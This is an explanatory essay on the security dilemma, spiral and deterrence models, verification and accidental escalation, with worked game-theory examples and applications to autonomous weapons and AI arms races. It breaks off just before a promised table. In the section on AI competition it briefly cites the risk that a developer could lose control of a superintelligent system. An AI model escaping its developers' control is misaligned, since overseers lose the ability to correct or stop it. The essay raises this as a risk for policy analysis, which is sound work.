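# The security dilemma and accidental escalation when military build-ups cannot be verified

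## What the security dilemma, accidental escalation and verification are

The security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Scholars of international relations use it to explain how states that are willing to leave each other alone can still end up in an arms race or at war. This happens largely because states lack information about each other. A government that could see exactly what its neighbour was building, and knew what it was for, would have far less reason to arm against it. Autonomous weapons may make the problem harder because much of what they can do depends on software, which other states can't photograph from a satellite or count as they would count vehicles.

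The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, started from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above states, tribes or other groups can protect them. Groups living side by side without such an authority fear attack, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". This can happen even if nobody wants conquest. Herz thought the dilemma was as old as human society and that the stand-off between two blocs with atom bombs was only its extreme case.

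The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view in the same year by asking how a war looks to those who study it long afterwards. During the fighting, each side sees only the enemy's sins. Butterfield (1950) argued in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* that the historian later often finds two parties who were each half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and a "terrible predicament" that had set them at cross-purposes. He thought people were still at fault, but that ordinary greed and wilfulness were enough to produce a terrible conflict without any exceptional criminal.

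*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the security dilemma the form most scholars now use. Jervis observed that in private life people can usually protect themselves without endangering anyone. Bars on a window, for example, alarm only burglars. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade. Before the First World War, British ministers saw the growing German fleet as directed against Britain. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade already were to the British navy.

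Yet states are not always at war, even though anarchy is constant. Jervis put the puzzle as "Why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer lies in the payoffs to arming and to restraint, which formal models work out in detail, and the rest lies in two variables.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

One of the variables is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. It covers two separate questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. The cost ratio mostly affects arms races. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller again, and the arms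 race settles down. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis, when a state has good reason to attack immediately if it expects war and thinks the first strike will decide the outcome.

The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an outsider can tell one use of a technology from another, such as defensive from offensive or civilian from military. Jervis was concerned with offence and defence. If defensive forces look different from offensive ones, a state can buy them without frightening anyone. Status-quo states, his term for states satisfied with things as they are, can then recognise each other, get a warning when a neighbour starts buying weapons for attack, and agree to ban those weapons.

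Many people have doubted that anyone can distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Jervis concedes much of this. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them. He still thinks some cases are clear. A fort cannot occupy territory, and weapons that work only by surprise are almost always for attack. He counts missiles on submarines as defensive because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main means of attacking the other side's submarines. Land-based missiles could serve equally well to retaliate against cities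 or to destroy the rival's missiles on the ground.

A state gets its warning only if its rival cannot disguise the purchase of offensive weapons and needs a fair amount of time to complete it. Jervis held that this is almost always so, but he was writing in 1978 about tanks, ships and missiles. The assumption matters a great deal for software, because a change of code may be both quick and invisible.

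The two variables together give four situations. The examples are Jervis's own.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces | Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | A milder dilemma. Example: most periods of history |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example (hypothetical): rivals that rely on missile submarines and are very good at hunting them | Doubly stable. Example: Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons |

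When attack has the advantage and all forces look alike, a state that wants only safety buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has the same reason to use them first. Jervis says no historical case fits this description completely, and he admits the theory cannot easily explain how the European powers got through several earlier crises without war. When forces look alike but defence has the advantage, a state cannot infer its neighbour's intentions from the kind of weapons the neighbour buys. It can still learn something from the quantity, and it can safely react slowly.

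The submarine case shows how a true security dilemma might develop in a world that starts without one. Each side could prove its good faith by not building the means to hunt the other's submarines. But Jervis expected states to be strongly tempted to build them, because a state that knows it would never exploit such an advantage is likely to assume that its rival knows this too.

Europe before 1914 appears twice in the table because the actual military balance differed from what leaders believed. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, but most decision makers believed the opposite and planned for a short war in which whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation. Jervis argues that if they had understood the defender's advantage, even Germany, with powerful enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure behind strong defences. Mistaken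 beliefs about weapons caused the harm, and leaders could repeat the error with any weapon that major powers have never used against each other, because they have to rely mostly on beliefs about how it would perform.

### Spirals and deterrence

A spiral is a mutual build-up of arms, driven by fear, between states that would each have preferred restraint. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, contrasted the spiral model of war with what he called the World War II model, which largely underlies deterrence theory. In the spiral model, two states could have bridged their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility and confirms the other's fears by relying on threats. In the World War II model, one state really is aggressive. It attacks because it underestimates other states' willingness to fight, and they may have encouraged this mistake by offering compromises that it took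 for weakness.

The two models give opposite advice about the same event. Suppose a rival doubles its missile force. If it acted out of fear, a matching build-up will frighten it further, so the sensible reply is reassurance. But if it is preparing to take something, reassurance will encourage it, and the sensible reply is firmness. The missiles look the same either way. Jervis observes that people who argue over the models mostly disagree about what a particular state wants, rather than about theory. A government that can see neither its rival's forces nor its aims has no good way to settle that question, and it may fall back on the lessons of the last war. British leaders in the 1930s did roughly this when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

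Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too. He cites the American official Richard Perle, who argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, since it would lose only money if the Soviet Union turned out to be peaceful. If the spiral model is right, this argument fails because the build-up itself gives a peaceful rival something to fear.

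However, a worsening exchange of threats does not prove that the spiral model applies. The United States and Japan took one hostile step after another through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis reads these steps as revealing that the two states' goals had been incompatible all along, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it. The historians Patrice Higonnet and Geoffrey Blainey disagreed in much the same way about the Seven Years' War. Higonnet saw a trivial quarrel that two governments inflated by accident, while Blainey saw a contest for North America from the start. Jervis warns that it may be impossible to establish what a state intended even with every archive open, which limits how much any historical case can settle.

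### Accident, misjudgement and choice

Accidental escalation starts from an event no leader ordered, such as a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act. A single event of this kind might start a war, whatever the two sides had been building. If a patrol drone misidentified a fishing boat as a warship and sank it, and the boat's government replied by shelling a naval base, the escalation would be accidental. Such events are dangerous because the government on the receiving end sees the damage but has to guess whether anyone ordered it. The worse it already thinks of its rival, the less likely it is to conclude that the cause was a malfunction.

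Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act has an effect on the other side that nobody foresaw. The American advance towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, during the Korean War is a good example. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, Jervis recounts, American leaders concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain it, so a misjudgement about one advance hardened their view of China in general. In deliberate escalation, by contrast, leaders choose the wider war or knowingly accept it, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

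A deliberate first strike can be pre-emptive or preventive. A state pre-empts because it believes an attack is imminent. It starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Germany had both motives in 1914. The belief that striking first would bring a major advantage made war hard to avoid once the crisis was severe, but German leaders also thought that a quick victory would soon be out of reach. Jervis concludes that a preventive war might have come even without the pressure to pre-empt. Proof that no attack is under way may calm a state that fears an imminent attack, but it does not address fears about the future balance of power.

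Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Between nuclear powers it depends above all on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses a broader term, strategic stability, for a balance in which states feel no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose one.

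### Looking, checking and reassuring

If the security dilemma comes from uncertainty, inspection is the obvious remedy. Jervis argued that it can ease the dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate as long as the other does. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of future dangers, but it cannot show what a state will want later.

States can learn about each other's military forces through transparency, verification and unilateral monitoring. Transparency is openness about forces, plans or spending, whether or not an agreement requires it. Verification is collecting information and using it to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement, so it requires an agreement with terms specific enough to be broken. No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, so for now there is no such agreement on them to verify. Some of the information used in verification comes from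 unilateral monitoring, which is watching a rival without its cooperation, using satellites, signals interception or spies.

What a state chooses to show is weak evidence by itself. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have been reassured if he had read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis replies that if the British had been able to read the telegrams, Russia could have used them to deceive, so they would not have been believable. Deeper access would be more convincing, but the access that proves compliance can also reveal a state's weaknesses to the inspecting side, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

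A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or a notification, that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. Horowitz traces these measures to the Cold War, when they served rivals who shared an interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. A hotline might keep the sinking of the fishing boat from escalating, but neither government would learn from it how many drones the other had or what the drones' software allowed them to do.

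### Autonomous weapons and the evidence about them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Weapons range from remotely controlled to fully autonomous. A person steers a remotely controlled weapon and decides on every shot. A more automated weapon finds and proposes targets, and a person approves each attack. A supervised weapon attacks on its own while someone watches and can call it off. A fully autonomous weapon attacks when nobody is watching or nobody could step in in time. Supervised and fully autonomous weapons both meet the definition, since neither waits for a person before it fires.

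In practice the boundaries are blurred. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn approval into a formality, so that a weapon nominally under human control behaves much like one that is not. The same aircraft may also be able to operate at several points on the range, depending on its settings. A rival would then have to work out who or what decides to fire, in addition to the older question of whether the weapon is for attack or defence.

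There are arguments both for and against the view that all this makes fear-driven arming and accidental war more likely. Horowitz lists the usual worries about military artificial intelligence, including machine miscalculation, accidents and fighting too fast for people to stop. He also notes that awareness of those risks could make leaders more careful about where they use it. Under his own theory, which is based on how much people trust a new technology at each stage of its life, both sides could be right at different times. He writes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment", referring chiefly to nuclear forces, where he thinks the integration of artificial intelligence is at too early a stage to study. Evidence on autonomous weapons more generally is lacking because no two major powers have fought a war against each other using them.

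So the evidence has to be indirect. It comes from formal models, technical analysis of what an outsider could observe, past arms races and false alarms, war games and experiments, the history of arms inspection, and research on checking software. All of it requires reasoning from one setting to another, which can mislead. The leaders of 1914, for example, wrongly expected the next war to be quick and decisive because Bismarck's wars had been.

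## Models of arming when rivals cannot see each other's forces

Formal models can quantify how much a state must trust its rival before restraint makes sense. Suppose that states A and B must each decide whether to build a new weapon, and neither can see the other's choice until it is too late to change its own. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first.

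| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. A's average payoff is 4p if it holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it arms. Holding back is at least as good only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which requires p to be at least 2/3. If A puts the chance at 60%, it will arm, even though B may want the same things as A and both would be twice as well off if neither armed than if both did.

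Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Some writers call it a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, or outcomes where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone: both hold back, or both arm.

If the payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, arming pays 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every p. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would get 5 by arming and only 4 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust cannot prevent arming. Only a change in the payoffs could, such as a penalty for arming or the prospect of losing future cooperation.

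The two games also differ in what a state gains from seeing its rival's choice. In the stag hunt, if B could see A hold back before choosing, B would hold back too, because it would get 4 instead of the 3 it would get by arming. Neither would need to trust the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would arm to take advantage of A's restraint.

The 2/3 threshold depends heavily on the payoff to a state that holds back alone. If that payoff falls from 0 to −4, A needs to be 86% sure that B will hold back too. If good defences raise it to 1.5, A needs to be only 33% sure. Jervis's offence-defence balance affects the threshold through this payoff. For an untried weapon, governments have to guess the payoff as well as the rival's choice.

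### How a small fear can make everyone arm

In the stag hunt above, both states know each other's payoffs, so sensible governments ought to be able to settle on restraint. Jervis thought spirals occurred partly because leaders did not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even perfectly rational governments that fully understand the spiral may all arm because they are slightly unsure of each other's motives.

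In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government knows its own cost of building the weapon, c, but not its rival's. The cost includes moral and political objections as well as money, so a peaceful government has a high c. If neither side builds, both get 0. A government that holds back while its rival builds loses d, which is larger than any possible c, so every government would build if it were sure that its rival would. A government that builds pays c and gains a small bonus, μ, if its rival holds back. If its c is lower than μ, it builds whatever its rival does. Baliga and Sjöström assume that such governments are rare.

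A government that thinks its rival will build with probability q should build if

c ≤ (1 − q)μ + qd.

Suppose, as an invented example, that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with d = 12 and μ = 0.5. Then 5% of possible governments always build. Against a 5% risk, any government with a cost below 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.075 should build as well, which brings the share to about 11%. Every government can work this out, so each now faces an 11% risk, and the cut-off rises to 1.74. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 17%, 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%.

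Governments reason this way before anyone has built anything. A very peaceful government arms because it fears a slightly less peaceful one, which arms out of the same kind of fear. The chain continues down to a government that always arms, though neither side may have such a government. Thomas Schelling described this cycle in 1960. Making aggressors rarer lengthens the chain but does not break it. With μ = 0.05, only one government in 200 always arms, but the chain still ends with 100% of governments arming.

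The result depends on the spread of possible costs. If F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less, everyone arms whenever F(c) × d ≥ c at every cost. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It means that for a government at any level of reluctance, there are enough less reluctant governments to frighten it into arming. The condition always holds when costs are spread evenly.

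Suppose instead that 5% of governments still have costs below 0.5, another 5% are spread between 0.5 and 8, and the remaining 90% have costs between 8 and 10. The chain now stops with 5.4% of governments building. Every government could still arm, since each would build if it expected its rival to, but general restraint becomes possible too. An earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997) had only "greedy" states and "security seekers", and the security seekers had no reason to arm if greedy states were rare enough.

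The chain also requires each government to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew one government's true cost, restraint would again be possible whenever that cost exceeded 1.075, which happens 89% of the time with the evenly spread costs above. So a single government that could prove its reluctance might stop the spiral for both. But reluctance is a motive, and inspectors learn little about motives by counting drones.

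### When talk is enough

Talk alone seems unlikely to prevent an arms race. Whatever a government plans to do, it wants its rival not to arm, so it has every reason to call itself peaceful. Expecting tougher governments to admit what they are does not help. The admission would prompt the rival to arm, so they would rather pose as peaceful, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race then follows whatever anyone says.

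They did find an odd pattern of messages that works. The toughest governments, including those that always arm, lie and call themselves doves. Fairly tough governments call themselves hawks, and the rest truthfully call themselves doves. If both sides claim to be hawks, neither builds. If only one claims to be a hawk, both build. If both claim to be doves, the peaceful governments hold back and the liars build.

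Fairly tough governments are willing to say hawk because they care most about matching what the rival does. Saying hawk gets them into more arms races, but they know what the rival will do. It also takes them out of the group that says dove, which breaks the chain. That group now consists of many peaceful governments and a few liars, so the peaceful ones no longer have to worry about the nearly peaceful governments in between. If governments that always arm are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero, though a peaceful government occasionally trusts a liar and loses d.

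Talk helps only under some fairly strong assumptions. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and talk achieves nothing. If striking first brings a large advantage, the game may turn into a prisoner's dilemma, where talk is useless. Talk also cannot solve the problem if the danger comes from a faulty warning system rather than from doubt about the other side's motives.

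### Hidden arming as a cause of preventive war

A state that expects to fall behind may attack instead of joining an arms race. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why governments fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some division of the stakes would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself to be generous later, when it will be strong enough to take more.

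In a simple example, states A and B share something worth 100 a year for two years. A is stronger today and would win a war with probability 0.8, but next year B will have a new weapon and A's chances will fall to 0.2. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner gets everything from then on. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, B can offer it at most 100 this year. Next year B could expect 70 from fighting, so it will leave A no more than 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most 130 to A, so A attacks now.

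The war is wasteful even though neither side has misunderstood anything. B can expect only 30 from it, and both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 100 this year and 55 next year. But A knows that B would not hand over the 55 once B had the weapon.

The missing promise does not cause war by itself. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013), a review of models of this kind, shows that two fully informed states can still keep the peace if the rising one can pay enough along the way. War requires some limit on those payments, and in the example B has nothing to give beyond this year's 100. Concessions can also fail if even a small one would make the recipient much stronger.

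The example takes B's new weapon as given, but governments usually choose whether to start weapons programmes. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014) and found that the outcome depends on whether A can see B arming. If A can, the threat of attack deters B. Suppose that without the weapon the two would split each year's 100 in line with their present strength, 80 to A and 20 to B. Over two years, B would get 40 by not arming and 30 if it armed openly and A attacked. So B does not arm, and there is no war.

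If B can arm in secret, it might collect 20 this year and 70 next year and present A with a fait accompli. A has to decide whether to attack without knowing whether B is arming. War now is worth 150 to A, while peace is worth 160 if B is not arming but at most 110 if it is. A should therefore attack once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B is arming.

Neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If A never attacked, B would always arm. If A always attacked, B would have no reason to arm, and A would then have no reason to attack. In equilibrium both sides act unpredictably, and the chance that B is secretly arming stays at 20%, so four out of five of A's attacks hit a state that was not arming. If preventive war worked better and was worth 155 to A, A would attack when the chance of arming was only 10%, and nine out of ten attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro concluded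 more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that has no weapons programme. Their main illustration was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

This can happen only if the suspected shift in power is large compared with the cost of fighting and an attack could prevent it. New software for a fleet of drones would be very easy to hide, but it is less clear that a rival would expect it to shift power that much, or could destroy the software by bombing.

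### When secrecy deters

Secrecy can also protect a state. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 by invading an unarmed neighbour and lose 80 by invading an armed one. It will not invade if it thinks the neighbour is more than 20% likely to be armed. A neighbour that lets the attacker believe the chance is 25% is therefore safe without building any weapons, and an inspection would only expose its weakness.

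*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections by a big power. They found that ambiguity is a substitute for weapons. A small power that can keep its rival unsure has less reason to pay for a weapons programme, so refusing inspections can reduce the spread of weapons. However, the big power has to decide without information and may make serious mistakes, and ambiguity does not always save the small power from attack. Talk can help by triggering inspections when they are most valuable to the big power, but the tough messages that do so also make the small power more likely to arm.

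A suspicion of just over 20% prevented an attack in the invasion example but caused one in the example of secret arming. The results differ because a weapon the attacker believes is ready deters it, whereas a weapon it believes is still being developed gives it a reason to attack before the weapon is finished. Outsiders who cannot see a programme at all may not know which situation they are in, and two rivals may reach different conclusions.

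In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) studied a country with two adversaries. One would attack if the country looked weak, and the other would strike pre-emptively if it seemed to be building up its strength. Revealing either weakness or a build-up would therefore provoke one of them. Whether ambiguity is the country's best policy depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

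Most of these models have only two players, which leaves out any third party that might join in. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, the computer scientist Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike a rival one has located, many of them about hypothetical alien civilisations. Ten assumed that the full set of players was known. Dam proved that the best course in a closed game may stop being best once there is an even chance that an unseen party will help or attack. The only exception is an agent that knows every other course would destroy it.

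### The objection that some states are aggressors

Realists, who see international politics as a struggle for power or security, disagree about how much the spiral explains. Randall Schweller, in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), objected that a spiral needs states that seek only security. If every state sought only security and the others could tell, none would have much to fear. He argued that states arm because some of them want more than they have, so a country that builds tanks because its neighbour plans to invade has judged the situation correctly.

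Baliga and Sjöström concede that their 2004 model cannot settle whether fear or undeterred aggression causes wars, because it assumes that fear does. The model does answer a narrower form of the objection, since in it a small chance of an aggressor is enough for everyone to arm, even if none exists. But talking lets the two sides avoid arming only if aggressors are very rare, and one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples shows what can happen otherwise. In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British fleet. The British knew that German strength was hard to assess but thought it was worth the risk to trust Hitler, whom Baliga and Sjöström classify as an insincere dove.

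States may also arm without fear or secrecy. *Bargaining and War* includes a model, based on work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator (1985), in which a poor country and a rich one divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. Each sees exactly what the other has built. The poor country can then demand tribute for not attacking, and the amount it gets depends on how many weapons each side has. Suppose the rich country has 8 units of resources and the poor one has 1, and that the poor country would lose half a unit in a war. The poor country puts everything it has into weapons. The rich one spends 2 units on weapons and gives 1.5 as tribute. There is no war, but a third of the two countries' combined resources goes to arms. Verification would not prevent this, because neither side has hidden anything. An agreement to limit weapons could, but the model assumes that the countries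 cannot make one.

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, draw on Thucydides and Hobbes, who thought that states fought out of greed and a desire for honour as well as fear. The stag hunt deals only with fear. If greed is common enough, A's estimate of p in the opening example falls below 2/3, and arming is the right decision.

So Schweller and the spiral theorists disagree largely about how often p is low for good reason. Modelling can't settle this, because the modeller assumes the payoffs and the share of aggressors, then derives what rational players would do. Fitting a model to a past arms race is also a weak test, because the modeller can usually choose payoffs that make the same events fit either a spiral or a failure to deter.

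### Two applications to competition over AI

Recent work applies these models to the most capable AI systems that governments or companies might develop, and assumes that these could shift power far more than any weapon now in service. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) worry that advanced AI might give the United States enough of an advantage to threaten other states' survival, and that one of those states might attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but the danger could arise if a rival merely believed it was.

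Their model adapts Fearon's work on how states signal their intentions. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a costly signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c. If B waits, A is certain to gain its advantage and decides whether to use it. If A uses it, an aggressive A gains V_D, a restrained A gains nothing, and B loses V_B, which is greater than c.

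A could reassure B by tying its hands, for example by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. This works only if A would lose at least V_D by breaking the promise. Otherwise an aggressive A would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. Ordinary damage to its reputation seems too small a loss, especially since a dominant state would care less about what others thought of it.

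B cannot tell from money that A spends in advance whether A is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive A has even more to gain from delaying the war, so it would pay any price that a restrained A would. This differs from many models of signalling, in which a sacrifice is convincing because only a sincere state would make it. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that A recovers by behaving well. For instance, A might house many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them.

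Even if a signal completely convinces B that A is restrained today, A's government may still change before the advantage arrives. If B puts the chance of a turn to aggression at r, its expected loss from waiting is r × V_B, so it waits only if r is no more than c/V_B. If B thinks subjugation would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, it waits only if that chance is 10% or less.

The result is bleak largely because the model assumes that A is certain to gain its advantage. A real government would doubt this. If B thought there was a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, a 50% chance that A would get it, and a 30% chance that A would use it, B would put the overall risk at 7.5% and would wait. Patell and Guest therefore think that restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure whether a side could gain such an advantage or would use it.

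Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and the leading countries, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Since AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", they expect states to disagree about the balance of power, which could lead both sides to go to war expecting to win.

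*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a more hopeful argument. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman grant this for the sake of argument and reply that racing would then be extremely dangerous for the state that did it. Rivals might attack to stop it, the developer might lose control of the system, and whoever did control it would have enough power to end democracy at home. A state that understood this would rather hold back as long as its rivals did. States would therefore face a trust dilemma, in which even imperfect verification would be worth having.

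They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. By the method used above, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least 1/9, or about 11%. Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is listed first. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma.

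That is a remarkably low bar, and it depends on the small gap between 0 and 1. If falling behind were worth −50 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the bar would rise to 86%. The small gap is justified only if joining the race would be nearly as disastrous as losing it, which Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are meant to show. In another of their examples, however, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A state concerned only with survival would then build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Adding the risks of war and of tyranny at home would lower that figure, but how far depends on estimates that nobody can check.

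They are also optimistic about verification because superintelligence projects currently need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread the work across many sites or use much less computing power. They expect arms control to fail for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and the technology will be everywhere in both. They leave autonomous military drones to separate agreements.

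## Models of how a mistake turns into a war

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could make two states that had built up their forces fight when both preferred peace. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) compares them to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Each would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

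Suppose that a state values peace at 10, striking first at 6, striking at the same moment as its rival at 3, and being struck first at 0.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 10 | 0 |
| State attacks | 6 | 3 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) on average and attacking is worth 6(1 − p) + 3p, so attacking becomes the better choice once p passes 4/7, or about 57%. If striking first is worth 9 instead of 6, the threshold falls to 1/4. Both states still prefer peace to any kind of war, but each now needs much less evidence that its rival will attack before it is rational to strike.

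Schelling's shortcut for finding these thresholds is to divide the state's loss from attacking a rival that would have waited by its loss from waiting for a rival that attacks. The state should strike if the odds of being attacked are higher than this ratio, which is 4 to 3 in the first case and 1 to 3 in the second.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, called such a threshold the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) uses the simpler assumption that a state that strikes first does equally well whatever its rival was planning. The critical risk is then the difference in payoff between peace and striking first, divided by the difference in payoff between peace and being struck. With the payoffs above, it is 40% or 10%.

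Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy these missiles on the ground, so they were mainly useful for an American first strike. They would slightly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first, which seemed to help deterrence, but they would also make being struck first worse for the Soviet Union. If that payoff fell from 0 to −10, the Soviet critical risk would drop from 40% to 20%, and Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect because they can survive an attack and wait. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that did not have to "go off like a match" in a fireworks factory whenever warning lights flashed.

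### How warning systems make fear grow

Schelling found that, between calculating governments, small fears need not build on each other, with each side growing more likely to attack because the other might. Suppose both sides know that each has a 20% chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps through madness or a mechanical fault. If each would choose to strike first only when the chance of being attacked exceeded 25%, neither has a reason to do so, and each can see that the other has none either. The risk stays at 20% a side. If one side's chance of attacking for no good reason were 30%, its rival would choose to attack. The first side would know this and attack too, so war would be certain.

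In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arming, fear compounds because each government is unsure of the other's costs. Schelling removed that kind of doubt by treating the risks as public knowledge. He found that fear can still grow in another way, even if both governments are perfectly rational.

A warning system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. Without more money or ingenuity, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will therefore act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear, so it also acts on weaker evidence. A cabinet without a warning system can behave similarly if chance decides which ministers attend a vote on whether to attack, and more ministers favour attack as the danger grows.

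In a made-up example, each side's chance of attacking by mistake in a crisis is 1% plus half the chance it gives its rival of attacking. As each side reacts to the other's risk, its own rises from 1% to 1.5%, then to 1.75%, and settles at 2%. If each side adds nine-tenths of its rival's risk instead of half, the risk settles at 10%. If each adds all of it, the risk never settles. In general, the risk settles only if the product of the two sides' fractions is less than one, so a calm government that reacts weakly can partly offset a nervous one that reacts strongly. If the calm side adds 0.3 times its rival's risk and the nervous side adds 1.5 times, their risks settle at 2.4% and 4.5%.

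Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling even found cases in which two similar states would do best with no warning systems at all. But he saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because a system's sensitivity depends partly on how long its owner will wait to be sure, and the other side cannot inspect that decision in advance. The corresponding setting in an autonomous weapon is how high the estimated probability that something is hostile must be before the weapon fires.

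He suggested that states instead change things their rivals can see. A state might visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or pay for a better warning system for its rival. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other benefits from buying him one. But he warned that some improvements to warning systems would lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms. A third state that might attack also makes both sides less willing to lower their guard.

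### What time to check is worth

Schelling's model of warning does not include time. A simple assumption can show how speed might matter: false alarms take ten minutes on average to resolve, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution. Staff who have not yet found the error then have the same chance of finding it in the next minute, however long they have already searched. The share of false alarms still unresolved after t minutes is e^(−t/10).

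The last column of the table gives the chance that an alarm is real if nobody has resolved it by then, on the added assumption that one alarm in ten is real.

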